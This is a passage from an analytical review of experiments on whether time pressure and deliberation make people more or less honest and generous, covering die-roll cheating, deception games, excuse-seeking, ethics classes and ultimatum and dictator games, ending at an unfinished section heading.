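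We would also expect a null result if neither group deliberated much. In the original Experiment 2, students took an average of 4.6 seconds to roll and report with a time limit and 10.3 seconds without one. Nothing required the unhurried students to spend the extra 5.7 seconds thinking about right and wrong.

### Lies that people can prepare

In *Honesty saves time (and justifications)*, Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013) objected to the original die-roll experiments because a person can decide to report a six before touching the die. A time limit that starts with the roll may then come too late to affect the decision.

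Foerster and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which people reported rolls of an eight-sided die, either at once or after shaking the cup again. Among the 28 people with usable data, immediate reports were honest on average in the first half of the session, while delayed reports were inflated. This difference disappeared in the second half. They concluded that dishonesty is "the dark side of human deliberation".

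Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2013), in *Honesty requires time*, replied that this experiment had not manipulated time pressure, and that shaking the cup again may have distracted people or drawn their attention to the high numbers they could have rolled. They accepted that lying on instruction takes effort, but argued that the same does not follow for a simple lie told for money. They also argued that if people had decided on their lies before rolling, a time limit would have made no difference, but in their data it did. In the replications since then, the time limit made no difference, which undercuts this last argument.

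In *Color me honest!* (2024), Hausladen and Nikolaychuk tried to prevent people from preparing a lie. In their preregistered experiment, 229 people rolled either an ordinary die or one with a different color on each side. Those with the colored die learned what a color paid only when they moved the cursor over its button on the reporting screen, so they could not know in advance which lie would pay best. With the ordinary die, hurried people reported higher numbers than unhurried people, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.062). With the colored die, time pressure had no effect. This fits the idea that hurried people cheat only when they have a lie ready, but the evidence is weak because each group had fewer than 60 people.

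### Deception games

Capraro's 2017 experiment, *Does the truth come naturally?*, used a different method to keep people from preparing an answer. The computer assigned each participant to Group 1 or Group 2 and asked for the group's number. A true answer paid the participant and an anonymous partner $0.10 each, while a false one paid the participant $0.20 and the partner $0.09. Participants knew the payments in advance but saw their group number only on the decision screen. Half had to answer within five seconds, and the other half had to think carefully for at least 30.

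*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues, 2019) reports that 43 percent of hurried people lied, compared with 56 percent of those who had to wait.

Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018), in *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game*, pointed out two problems with this design. First, a lie raised the total payment from $0.20 to $0.29 and cost the partner only a cent, so people who thought it over might have lied because lying did more good overall. Second, the true answer was on the screen, so a hurried person might have typed it without any honest impulse.

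Their new experiment removed both problems. A lie now paid $0.15 to the participant and $0.05 to the partner, which left the total unchanged. Half of the participants saw their own group's number, and the other half saw their partner's and had to infer their own. If hurried people copied the number on the screen, time pressure should make those who saw their partner's number less honest. The table gives the percentage of the 1,389 participants who told the truth.

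| Number on the screen | Time pressure | Time delay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | 65.5% | 56.8% | 8.7 points |
| Partner's group | 72.5% | 69.7% | 2.8 points |

Only the difference in the first row was significant, but some copying may still have occurred. If copying raises honesty in the first row by as much as it lowers honesty in the second, averaging the two rows cancels its effect. The average is then an increase in honesty of about 5.8 points, which is significant, with a margin of error of about five points. Copying would add about three points to the increase in the first row and subtract about three in the second.

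Capraro and colleagues suggest another reason for the smaller effect in the second row. Seeing the partner's number may have reminded everyone that a lie would hurt somebody, which would also explain why honesty was higher there overall. They avoided selection bias by keeping everyone in the analysis, including the more than 90 percent of hurried people who took longer than five seconds.

We cannot tell from the experiment whether hurrying made people honest or waiting made them dishonest, because every group answered under a time rule. People who have to "think carefully" for half a minute about a choice between two numbers may also conclude that there is something to calculate.

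Gunia and colleagues (2012) had found the opposite in an earlier deception game, in which people lied less when they had time to contemplate. According to counts by Köbis and colleagues, 15 of the 34 people in the more intuitive condition lied, compared with four of the other 30. The difference is large, but with only 64 participants, the study is much weaker evidence than Capraro's two studies.

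### Noticing the chance to lie

If people are more honest under time pressure, it may be because they run out of time before deciding to lie, not because their first impulse is honest. To lie for money, a person has to notice that she can, work out which false answer pays, and then decide to give it.

Lohse and colleagues (2018) also found more honesty under time pressure. Köbis and colleagues count 43 liars among 188 hurried people (23 percent) and 41 among 117 others (35 percent). This difference could arise even if hurrying made nobody more inclined to tell the truth. If 35 percent of people in both groups would lie when they saw the opportunity, but a third of the hurried people missed it, about 23 percent of the hurried group would lie, as in the data.

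This explanation is less convincing for Capraro and colleagues' experiment, because they admitted only people who had correctly answered which choice would earn them the most, and who therefore knew that lying paid. These people still had to work out which number to report after seeing the decision screen, which took time. Hurried people who saw the partner's number took 11.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 for those who saw their own. To rule out missed opportunities, researchers would need to ask participants afterward whether they had realized they could lie, and compare only those who had.

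### The abstract and the concrete victim

Köbis and colleagues proposed that the results conflict because the experiments differ in who loses money. Cheating on a die roll takes money from a research budget, whereas lying in a deception game usually takes it from another participant. Their team included Shalvi, Bereby-Meyer, Rand and Verschuere, who had published evidence on different sides of the dispute. They pooled 73 effects from experiments with 12,711 people that compared a condition promoting intuition with a control condition.

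Across the 57 effects where the victim was abstract, such as a research budget, intuition increased lying. The log odds ratio was 0.38, so intuition multiplied the odds of lying by about 1.46. If 40 in 100 people would otherwise lie, that increase would raise the number to about 49. Across the 16 effects where the victim was a concrete person, intuition had no clear effect (log odds ratio −0.04).

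Köbis and colleagues suggest that intuition favors selfish lies but also, in line with the social heuristics hypothesis, kindness to others. When a lie hurts a specific person, the two tendencies cancel out.

The difference between the two kinds of victim was not quite significant (*p* = 0.052). The results also varied so much that an experimenter can't predict much from knowing only that the victim is abstract, since the true effects in that case could plausibly range from more than halving the odds of lying to multiplying them by five.

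The kindness that is supposed to cancel the selfish impulse also looks too weak to do so. Liars increased from 40 to 49 in a hundred, or nine percentage points, while the pooled experiments on cooperation found that intuition raised contributions by only one or two points, excluding emotion instructions. This gap is wide, although the comparison is rough because the two figures measure different behavior.

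The methods used to promote intuition are also a concern. Thirty of the 73 effects came from depletion, which included tiring tasks and loss of sleep, but the large multi-laboratory tests found that tiring tasks barely reduce self-control. Small studies may also have inflated the result. In a separate analysis of how much people lied, the 14 most precise studies with an abstract victim showed no effect on average, and adding the other 31, which were smaller, raised the estimate to 0.26 standard deviations. Significant results in that analysis were also more likely to have been published. The analysis of how many people lied did not show this pattern.

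Only 14 effects came from experiments using time pressure, and they show no clear pattern by victim. The table shows the percentage of people who lied in several experiments with time limits, including one by Barcelo and Capraro that found no effect.

| Experiment | Who loses from a lie | People | Liars, time pressure | Liars, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunia and colleagues | Another participant | 64 | 44% | 13% |
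| Capraro, 2017 | Another participant | 1,013 | 43% | 56% |
| Capraro and colleagues, own number shown | Another participant | 705 | 35% | 43% |
| Capraro and colleagues, partner's number shown | Another participant | 684 | 28% | 30% |
| Lohse and colleagues | Nobody in particular | 305 | 23% | 35% |
| Barcelo and Capraro | Nobody in particular | 689 | 15% | 15% |

If the victim determined how time pressure affects lying, the last two rows should show more lying under time pressure, but neither does. The replications by Van der Cruyssen and colleagues don't show it either, and the meta-analysis included only a 17-person pilot from them. The best evidence that intuition makes people honest toward a concrete victim comes from Capraro's studies, which all used nearly the same game. Something else about that game, such as having to find the false answer on the spot, could explain their results.

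### Experiments that changed the victim

A fairer test holds the task constant and changes only who loses. Pitesa and colleagues (2013) did this with a depleting task instead of a time limit. According to Cheng and colleagues, depleted people cheated less when their gains came at another participant's expense and more when the gains did not. But each group had only 22 to 26 people, and the study was not preregistered.

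Cheng and colleagues ran a larger, preregistered test of time pressure and analyzed data from 764 people in China. Participants rolled a virtual die three times on their phones and were asked to report the first roll, earning one yuan for each point they reported. Some believed they were sharing seven yuan with another player, who would get whatever they did not take, and others believed they were playing alone. Half had 13 seconds for the whole task, and the rest had no time limit. Because the software recorded the rolls, the researchers could identify each person who cheated.

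| | Time pressure | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete victim | 30.9% cheated | 29.3% cheated |
| Abstract victim | 23.0% cheated | 20.4% cheated |

Time pressure made no significant difference with either kind of victim. The abstract-victim condition resembles Shalvi's Experiment 1, which the earlier replications had not tested. It showed no sign of the large effect reported there.

Cheng and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence against Köbis and colleagues than its size suggests. The figures from Köbis and colleagues imply that the effect of intuition should differ between the two kinds of victim by 0.42 in log odds. Cheng and colleagues found a difference of 0.08, with a margin of error of about 0.65, so the predicted difference remains possible. The time limit was also mild, since hurried people finished in 10.4 seconds on average and the others in 14.1. The researchers excluded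 a third of their recruits, many for not completing the task. If hurrying made more people give up, this could have made the groups less comparable.

Contrary to expectations, people cheated more when another player stood to lose (30 percent) than when no other player did (22 percent). Cheng and colleagues suggest that sharing a pot with an opponent may have felt like a contest, in which trying to win seemed acceptable. If so, a concrete victim can also seem like a rival, and an experimenter who wants to know whether people hesitate to hurt someone has to separate that reluctance from the effect of competition.

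## Experiments that supply or remove excuses

If the players in China cheated an opponent because the game felt like a contest, the contest was their excuse. Excuses matter to the dispute over deliberation because someone who thinks for longer has more time to find one.

According to self-image accounts of selfishness, people want to benefit themselves but also to think of themselves as decent. A woman who finds a wallet, for example, wants to keep the cash and still feel decent, so she looks for a reason that would let her do both, perhaps that the owner is rich or can't be traced. If the reason seems too weak, she tries another. Once she finds one she can accept, she stops looking and doesn't consider objections to it.

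The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the general theory in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade an impartial observer. In one of her experiments, women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than other women by an article claiming that caffeine harms women. Men, whom the claim did not threaten, showed no such pattern.

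Jonathan Haidt gave reasons a smaller role in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). He argued that people make most moral judgments by intuition and reason afterward, like a lawyer defending a client. He was mainly explaining how people judge conduct, not whether they share or cheat, but his view and Kunda's also lead to different predictions about conduct. If reasons only defend a choice already made, taking away a good excuse should change how a person explains the choice but not the choice itself. If Kunda is right, a person who can't find a usable reason may have to give up the selfish choice.

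The effect of deliberation then depends on how easy excuses are to find. Suppose each reason a person considers has an independent one-in-five chance of being good enough to justify a selfish choice. Someone who considers one reason finds an excuse 20 percent of the time, and someone who considers three finds at least one 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8³). Thinking longer makes no difference if an excuse is already obvious. It can also turn up reasons against the selfish choice.

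### Avoiding knowledge of harm

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang gave dictators an excuse by letting them stay ignorant of what the other person would receive. In the basic version, a dictator chose either $6 for herself and $1 for the other person, or $5 for each. In the hidden version, she knew her own payments but not the other person's, which depended on which of two equally likely situations applied.

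| Situation | Other person's payment if the dictator takes $6 | Other person's payment if the dictator takes $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | $1 | $5 |
| Interests agree | $5 | $1 |

She could find out which one applied by clicking a button, at no cost. A dictator who doesn't click can tell herself that the other person gets $3 on average whichever option she picks. Taking the $6 then seems to hurt nobody, and her only questionable act is not clicking.

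In the basic version, 27 percent of dictators took the $6. In the hidden version, 63 percent took it when interests conflicted, although the payments were identical and the information was free. *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports these figures and notes that the comparison involved only 35 people. In its replication with 213 people, where the other payment went to a children's hospital, the share rose from 17 to 55 percent. When samples as small as the original were drawn from the replication data, the average *p*-value was 0.08, so detecting even an effect this large in the original experiment took some luck.

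Larson and Capra (2009) also confirmed the result in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, using a double-blind procedure. In such games, this usually means that the experimenter can't link a choice to a person, which makes it less likely that dictators stayed ignorant to look good to someone else. But in a similar experiment by Lind and colleagues, 78 percent of dictators looked up the other person's payment, and hiding it did not significantly change how many chose selfishly. Small details of how experimenters present the choice seem to affect how many people look.

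Some dictators may also skip the button because they are incurious or in a hurry. Skipping it to protect one's self-image takes some sophistication, because a person has to suspect that she won't like the answer without holding that suspicion against herself.

### Risk and convenient beliefs

Christine Exley showed in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016) that people can use risk as an excuse not to give. She first found the donation, say $20, that each participant valued as much as receiving $10. She then found the certain payment that the participant valued as much as a gamble, such as a 95 percent chance that the charity would receive $20. The certain payment went to the charity in some comparisons and to the participant in others.

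Someone who dislikes risk should discount the gamble by the same proportion both times, for instance to $18 for the charity or $9 for herself. If she would take only $8 for herself instead of the gamble, she is treating the same risk as worse because it gives her a reason to keep money. Selfishness alone can't explain the difference, because the first step already accounted for how much she prefers her own money to a donation.

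Exley's participants discounted risky donations more when the alternative was money for themselves, even when the charity had a 95 percent chance of being paid. In a similar experiment, the economist Villeval and her co-authors found that people used ambiguity (unknown odds) as an excuse about as much as they used risk (known odds).

Di Tella and colleagues (2015) tested whether people also adopt convenient beliefs about others. An allocator and a partner each started with ten tokens. Some allocators could move up to eight tokens between the two accounts, and others only two. The partner could accept a $5 side payment that cut the value of every token from $1.50 to $0.50, and the experimenters counted accepting it as corrupt. Partners did not know how many tokens their allocator could move, so the number could not affect whether they accepted. Yet allocators who could take up to eight tokens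 were more likely to believe their partner was corrupt than those who could take only two.

Ahumada and colleagues repeated both experiments. The table gives the effect of each excuse in percentage points.

| Excuse and measure | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: more people choose selfishly | 36 | 38 |
| Risk: lower value placed on a risky donation | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| Belief: more allocators think their partner is corrupt | 32.5 | 22.5 |
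| Belief: higher estimate of corruption among all partners | 15.1 | 3.0 |

In the replication, the effect on beliefs about one's own partner just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), and the effect on estimates for all partners was close to zero. Ahumada and colleagues suggest that allocators may distort their beliefs only as far as they need to, and a selfish allocator needs to think badly only of their own partner. They had also made the instructions clearer, which may have made beliefs harder to distort. Ging-Jehli and colleagues (2019), who kept the original instructions, found results similar to the original for both beliefs.

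In the replication, allocators reported their beliefs after moving the tokens, so some may have adopted a low opinion of their partner to justify what they had already done, as Haidt's view implies. The experiments on ignorance and risk are better evidence that reasons affect conduct, because in them having an excuse changed what people chose.

Ahumada and colleagues did not find that the same people tended to use all these excuses. People who avoided information were no more likely to exploit risk or distort their beliefs, although openly selfish people were somewhat consistent. We might expect more overlap if the excuses all served one general need to feel decent. But people may differ in which excuses they find convincing, or they may feel that they can use only so many in front of the same experimenter. The samples were also small for testing this overlap.

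### Extra rolls of the die

*Justified ethicality* (Shalvi, Dana and colleagues, 2011) applied the idea to cheating. Participants rolled a die three times, but only the first roll counted. They lied less when the researchers let them see only one roll. In further tests, people judged a lie less unethical if the liar had seen the reported number on a roll that didn't count.

If everyone reported the best of three rolls, sixes would make up 42 percent of reports and the average would be 4.96, compared with 3.5 for honest reports. A cheater could therefore profit substantially without inventing a number. In the later time-pressure experiment by Shalvi and colleagues, the unhurried group averaged 3.87, which is consistent with about a quarter of them reporting their best roll and the rest reporting honestly.

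People in the 2011 experiment both produced the extra rolls and saw them, which complicates its interpretation. Bassarak (2017) points out that either could make the lie easier to justify.

### Whether thinking produces the excuse

The experiments by Dana, by Exley, by Di Tella and by Shalvi's team in 2011 varied whether an excuse was available or how useful it would be, but none manipulated deliberation. Their results support Kunda's claim that reasons can make a selfish choice possible, but they don't show that people have to think to find those reasons. For example, a dictator could skip the button within a second out of vague unease.

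Willful ignorance may even involve less deliberation. A dictator who avoids the information also avoids weighing $1 for herself against $4 for someone else. In the basic version of the game, dictators see both people's payments and have to face this tradeoff, and most choose fairly.

To test whether thinking is what allows people to cheat, an experiment has to vary how much they think. *Limited capacity to lie* varied cognitive load in a three-roll die task. Under low load, people inflated the roll that determined their pay. Under high load, their reports did not differ significantly from honest ones, and the two groups differed significantly from each other. Neither group inflated the two unpaid rolls, so the people under low load weren't just careless.

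This is what the excuse theory predicts if people need working memory to exploit the extra rolls. But they may equally need it to work out any profitable lie, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations because it had no condition without extra rolls. Other evidence conflicts with the theory. A time limit had no significant effect on cheating among the 764 people in China, who also rolled three times, and the meta-analysis by Köbis and colleagues found that promoting intuition increased lying when no particular person lost money. A better test would randomly assign both whether people have an excuse and how much they deliberate. The theory predicts that deliberation will increase cheating mainly when an excuse is available but takes some thought to find.

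### Zhong against Gunia

Two studies that manipulated deliberation in deception games reached opposite results. Zhong (2011), in *The Ethical Dangers of Deliberative Decision Making*, found that people lied more after solving math problems, and also when the instructions framed the choice as a decision rather than an intuitive reaction. In a third experiment, people who thought systematically about a charitable donation were less generous than people who relied on their feelings. Gunia and colleagues (2012) found that people lied less when they had time to think.

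According to a blog post that reprints a summary of Zhong's research, *Ethical Dangers of Deliberative Decision Making* (2023), 68.2 percent of people in a deliberative mindset were willing to lie, compared with 36.4 percent of people thinking intuitively. These percentages match 15 and 8 people out of 22, so each group may have had as few as 22 members. With groups that small, the gap of 32 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 28 points.

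The gap in Gunia's experiment was nearly as large in the other direction, with a margin of error of about 21 points. The share of people telling the truth rose from 56 to 87 percent when they had time to think, making them about one and a half times as likely to tell the truth. News coverage said they were more than five times as likely to do the right thing, but that figure matches the ratio of the odds.

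Chance could have exaggerated both results, but the procedures also differed. Zhong's participants solved math problems before the game that had nothing to do with lying. The problems may have put them in a calculating mood without making them think any longer about whether to lie. Gunia's participants were asked to contemplate the choice itself, which may have suggested to them that something moral was at stake. Zhong's comparison group was also encouraged to use intuition, so we can't tell from his figures whether deliberation increased lying or intuition reduced it. The type of victim probably doesn't explain the conflict, since both studies used deception games. According to the student journal Student Pulse, Gunia's players could gain $5 by misleading the other player, who would then get $5 instead of $10.

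In an interview with the Rotman School of Management, Zhong argued that people imagine cheating, feel guilty at the thought and hold back. He explains his findings mainly by this guilt rather than by excuses. If deliberation suppresses the guilt, people could become less honest without finding an excuse. To show that people had reasoned their way to an excuse, an experimenter would need evidence of the reasons they considered.

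Gunia and colleagues came closer to this by having some participants discuss the decision with someone else. In a 2011 article from the Kellogg School of Management, Gunia said that contemplation and moral conversations promoted honesty, while immediate choice and self-interested conversations worked against it. People who told the truth saw the situation as a moral one, and liars saw it as a matter of self-interest, both before and after they decided. This suggests that the content of people's thinking matters more than the amount.

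Zhong and J. Keith Murnighan, one of Gunia's co-authors, had worked together on *Compensatory Ethics*, so the two studies do not represent rival schools. That paper found that more time to deliberate led to less ethical decisions. Their later analysis suggested that earlier choices mattered. People who first chose ethically acted less ethically the next time, as if they had earned credit, while people who first chose unethically then acted more ethically. An experiment with several decisions could therefore give different results depending on their order.

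In the much larger deception game by Capraro and colleagues, people were less honest after a delay. This fits Zhong's result but isn't conclusive, because no participants could answer in their own time. The evidence is too weak to support practical advice for or against deliberation. The Kellogg article suggests that organizations require time for contemplation before important decisions, while Zhong asks whether business schools teach managers to deliberate too much. Arkan, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Trust Your Gut*, argue instead for normative deliberation, in which people consider their ethical obligations.

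### Arguments for behaving better

If people need an excuse to act selfishly, a good argument against doing so might stop them. A reminder of morality alone does not seem to be enough. Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) reported that people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, and attributed this to people's wish to think of themselves as honest. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) coordinated a replication in 25 laboratories and found that the reminder did not reduce cheating.

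Practice in moral argument may not improve conduct either. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, cite evidence that professional ethicists behave no better than other people of similar social background. Philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, yet they report eating it about as often. We would expect this if people mostly use moral reasoning to defend what they were going to do anyway.

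Their own study of 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, suggests the opposite. Some discussion sections read an article arguing that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, while others read Peter Singer's argument for giving money to charity instead of spending it on luxuries. Each section then debated its topic for 50 minutes, and students could also watch a related video. Two of the researchers expected the students who discussed meat to buy less of it, but Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

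The researchers obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. The drop came from many students buying somewhat less meat, not from a few becoming vegetarians, and it showed no sign of fading over several weeks.

The researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for one campus restaurant, but found no effect on voucher purchases. In each group, 18 students, about 10 percent of those who used the voucher, bought a meal without meat. Students used only a third of the vouchers, so this test was weak, but it was part of the original plan. The researchers obtained the receipts later and could not register their analysis of them in advance. They also could not fully randomize who attended which section.

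Even if the classes changed what students ate, the argument may not have been the cause. Vegetarians taught all the sections on meat, some told students about their own diet, and the video showed factory farms. Students who agreed more strongly that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical bought only slightly less of it (a correlation of −0.13), so a change of opinion can't easily explain the whole effect.

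*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a follow-up with 730 students. All of them read the article against eating meat, and half also watched a video. Comparing the two halves therefore tests the effect of the video but can't isolate the effect of the article. Schwitzgebel announced the study's result in a 2021 blog post, *Yep, It Replicates! Students Eat Less Meat After Studying the Ethics*. Jalil and colleagues (2020) independently found that students bought less meat after learning about the ethics of eating it.

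The argument for charity did not have a similar effect on opinions in the 2020 study. Students who had discussed it were less inclined than the meat group to say they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries. They may have resented the challenge or realized how much Singer was asking, since he counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury. The study did not measure whether they gave any money.

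*Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior* (Lindauer and colleagues, 2020) reports a preregistered experiment that tested whether an argument for giving increases donations. The argument built on Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, and added that evolution may explain why people care less about distant victims. People who read it gave more than people who read no appeal, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of a picture of a single child in need. The experiment did not vary how long people thought before donating, so it shows that an argument can increase giving, but not that more deliberation would.

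## Delay and time pressure in ultimatum and dictator games

An argument can increase donations without making anyone think longer. To isolate the effect of time, experimenters have rushed or delayed people's decisions in the ultimatum and dictator games. In the ultimatum game, they have focused on the responder, who may be angry about a low offer.

### Hurried responders

Sutter, Kocher and Strauß (2003), in *Bargaining under time pressure in an experimental ultimatum game*, compared responders under a tight time limit with responders under a very loose one. Those with the tight limit rejected similar offers significantly more often, but the difference disappeared with repeated play. Cappelletti, Güth and Ploner (2008), in *Being of two minds*, also found more rejections under time pressure. These results support what *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game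 offers* (2015) calls the automatic negative reciprocity hypothesis, which holds that people reject unfair offers automatically and need analytical thinking to accept them.

Guessing could produce the same result, as it could in a cooperation game. If few people would reject an offer after thinking about it, a deadline that makes some responders choose at random will increase rejections without making anyone angrier. Practice should make guessing rarer, which would explain why the effect disappeared with repetition. But practice could also weaken a real impulse, because a responder who has already decided the lowest offer she will accept doesn't have to decide again.

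If impaired deliberation causes rejections, adding cognitive load with a memory task should increase them too. Cappelletti and colleagues found that cognitive load had no effect. According to *Perceived relative social status and cognitive load influence acceptance of unfair offers*, De Neys and colleagues found fewer acceptances under load, while experiments with tiring tasks have found more acceptances, fewer, and no change. The results from tiring tasks are weak evidence, since such tasks barely reduce self-control. The conflicting results on cognitive load matter more, and they leave open the possibility that deadlines increase rejections by making people tense.

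Time pressure also made proposers offer more. In the published version of their paper, Cappelletti and colleagues (2011) concluded from people's behavior in both roles that hurried proposers did so for strategic reasons and not out of concern for the responder. A proposer who fears rejection and has no time to work out the lowest offer the responder would accept may offer more to be safe.

### A delay of ten minutes

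Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, tested the opposite treatment, a delay. They had 168 students in Maastricht play the ultimatum game once for 10 euros, half of them as proposers. All the responders saw their offers immediately. Some decided right away and filled in a questionnaire afterward, while the others filled in the questionnaire first, which delayed their decision by about ten minutes. The table gives the percentage of low offers that responders accepted.

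| Offer to the responder | Accepted without delay | Accepted after about ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 euro | 0% | 66% |
| 2 euros | 16% | 75% |

Both differences were statistically significant, but the change in acceptance of higher offers was not. The published abstract reports a similar contrast, with responders accepting under 20 percent of low offers without a delay and 60 to 80 percent with one.

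These effects are very large, but they come from very few people. Each condition had only 42 responders, most of whom would not have received a low offer, and an acceptance rate of 16 percent could mean that one person in six accepted. A much smaller true effect could have produced these figures by chance. Bosman and colleagues (2001) had reported little or no effect of a delay.

### A delay of 24 hours

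Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran a much larger test online, with 1,250 participants. Proposers could offer to split ten units evenly or to keep eight and give the responder two. For some pairs, each unit was worth one euro in cash. For others, it was a lottery ticket with an expected value of one euro and a small chance of winning 500 euros, meant to imitate high stakes.

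Responders accepted or rejected the offer and only then learned that they could change their minds. 24 hours later, an email took them back to the decision page, and the proposer learned only their final choice. The table covers the responders who received the uneven offer.

| Payment | Responders | Rejected at first | Rejected a day later | Switched to accepting | Switched to rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
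| Cash | 94 | 42.6% | 39.4% | 9 | 6 |
| Lottery tickets | 112 | 27.7% | 20.5% | 11 | 3 |

Oechssler and colleagues concluded that cooling off reduces rejections when the stakes seem high, but the evidence is thin. The lottery group's drop in rejections was significant (*p* = 0.029) only on a test that assumed in advance which way people would switch. Without that assumption, the *p*-value is 0.057. Rejections fell by about four percentage points more in the lottery group than in the cash group, with a margin of error of about ten points, so the type of payment may have made no difference.

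The cash result conflicts with Grimm and Mengel's. Responders offered 2 euros faced the same sums in both experiments, yet 31 of the 40 people who first turned down the cash in Oechssler's experiment still turned it down a day later. This may be because Oechssler's responders had already given an answer, while Grimm and Mengel's had not. Changing that answer meant admitting it was wrong, and about 7 percent never returned to the decision page, so their first answer stood. Oechssler and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower limit on the effect of cooling off.

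### Why waiting might lead people to accept

The usual explanation is that anger fades. A responder is annoyed to read that someone wants to keep 8 euros out of 10, and ten minutes of other activity lets the annoyance pass. She may also stay just as annoyed but care more about the money she would give up by rejecting the offer. Or she may no longer be thinking about the proposer and the insult when she decides.

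While they waited, Grimm and Mengel's responders answered one of three questionnaires. One asked neutral questions, such as the person's favorite color, one contained problems like those in intelligence tests, and one asked about social justice. Someone solving intelligence-test problems has little capacity left to think about the offer, so if waiting worked by letting people deliberate, that version should have had less effect than the neutral one. Grimm and Mengel found no significant difference between the versions. This fits fading anger better than deliberation, though only about 14 responders answered each version, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

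Oechssler and colleagues asked responders how they felt and why they changed their minds. At their final decision, people with the uneven offer reported more anger and envy than people with the even one, so a day's delay had not removed these feelings. The lottery players were no less angry than the cash players. Nine of the 11 lottery players who switched to accepting wrote something like "two lottery tickets are better than none," which suggests that the money had come to matter more to them again. Another explained that he now thought less about the proposer and only about himself, which is closer to forgetting the slight. The final screen repeated the offer, so nobody could have forgotten the offer itself. But people asked why they changed their minds may give whatever reason sounds sensible.

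The delayed responders in Maastricht had also worked for ten minutes before they decided. This may have made them less willing to give up part of their pay for that work, regardless of anger or reflection. An experimenter could separate some of these explanations by measuring anger before and after the wait, and by asking some responders to think about the offer while they waited and distracting others.

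### Ten seconds and ten minutes

A ten-second limit restricts the time a person has to decide, but neither of Grimm and Mengel's groups had a deadline. Responders in the group without a delay could have considered the offer for as long as they liked, and they still rejected more than four in five low offers, so having time to deliberate was not enough to make them accept. The delay changed how long ago the offer had arrived and what people had done since, both of which can affect a choice without changing how carefully people make it.

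Across the results for hurried and delayed responders, more thinking time doesn't consistently lead to more acceptance. A short enforced delay, like those used in cooperation experiments, may not change the decision of a responder who is still furious after 20 seconds.

Accepting more low offers is also not plainly more or less ethical. Accepting 2 euros out of 10 leaves both players richer and avoids a punishment that may have been spiteful. But it also rewards the proposer for being unfair, so a calmer responder may be both more forgiving and easier to exploit. With Grimm and Mengel's acceptance rates, a proposer who offers 1 euro to a delayed responder keeps 9 euros two times in three, or 6 on average, while an even split earns her at most 5. Without the delay, she would earn nothing from the 1-euro offer. Proposers knew about the delay in advance, and slightly more of them offered 1 euro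 or nothing when there was one (*p* = 0.06).

### Dictators and the prediction about gender

In the dictator game, nobody has provoked the person who decides, so hurrying her tests generosity without anger complicating the result. The social heuristics hypothesis makes a less clear prediction here. Cooperation creates a gain that two people can share by taking turns, but if one person gives $5 today and gets $5 back tomorrow, neither is better off. On a narrow reading of the hypothesis, daily life therefore gives people no reason to learn a habit of unilateral giving, though on a broader reading it does, because people who seem selfish may lose out in their other dealings.

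Rand, Brescoll and colleagues, in *Social Heuristics and Social Roles* (2016), argued that the broader reading holds mainly for women. People expect women to be unselfish and penalize those who are not, for example by liking them less or being less willing to hire and promote them. They expect this much less of men. If people make a habit of what usually benefits them, women should learn to give intuitively and men should not.

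One meta-analysis pooled 22 experiments with 4,366 people. Thirteen were the researchers' own previously unpublished experiments, including failed pilots. The analysis kept participants who had broken the time rules, which avoids the selection bias that had distorted the cooperation experiments. Promoting intuition raised women's giving by 3.8 percentage points of the sum they had to divide (interval 1.9 to 5.7). It lowered men's giving by 2.0 points, which was not quite significant. The difference between these two effects, about 5.5 points, was highly significant.

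Pooling was necessary because single experiments are far too small for this question. Suppose that giving has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, as it roughly did in three of these experiments, and that men and women are equally numerous. With *N* people in total, the difference between the effect on women and the effect on men has a standard error of 4 × 25 / √*N*. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5.5 points then requires

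5.5 = 2.8 × 4 × 25 / √*N*, so *N* ≈ 2,600,

and the average experiment had about 200 people. Researchers have had trouble detecting even the simpler difference in how much men and women give. Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson estimate it at 2.3 points in standard dictator games, and calculate that the typical study had a 9 percent chance of finding a gap of that size.

Rand and colleagues also looked for evidence that social roles were responsible. In three of their experiments, 1,831 participants had rated how well traits such as "dominant" and "tender" described them. Deliberation lowered giving by 7.8 points among women who described themselves in more masculine terms and made no difference among other women. Rand and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that all women face the same expectations and so acquire the same habit, but that only those who think of themselves as masculine override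 it on reflection.

This elaborate prediction was correct, but the data come from the same pool as the main result, so they do not independently confirm that result. All three experiments also relied on asking people to recall a time when intuition or reasoning had succeeded or failed, and recalling successes had no effect on puzzle scores in Isler and Yilmaz's comparison.

### What happened when more experiments came in

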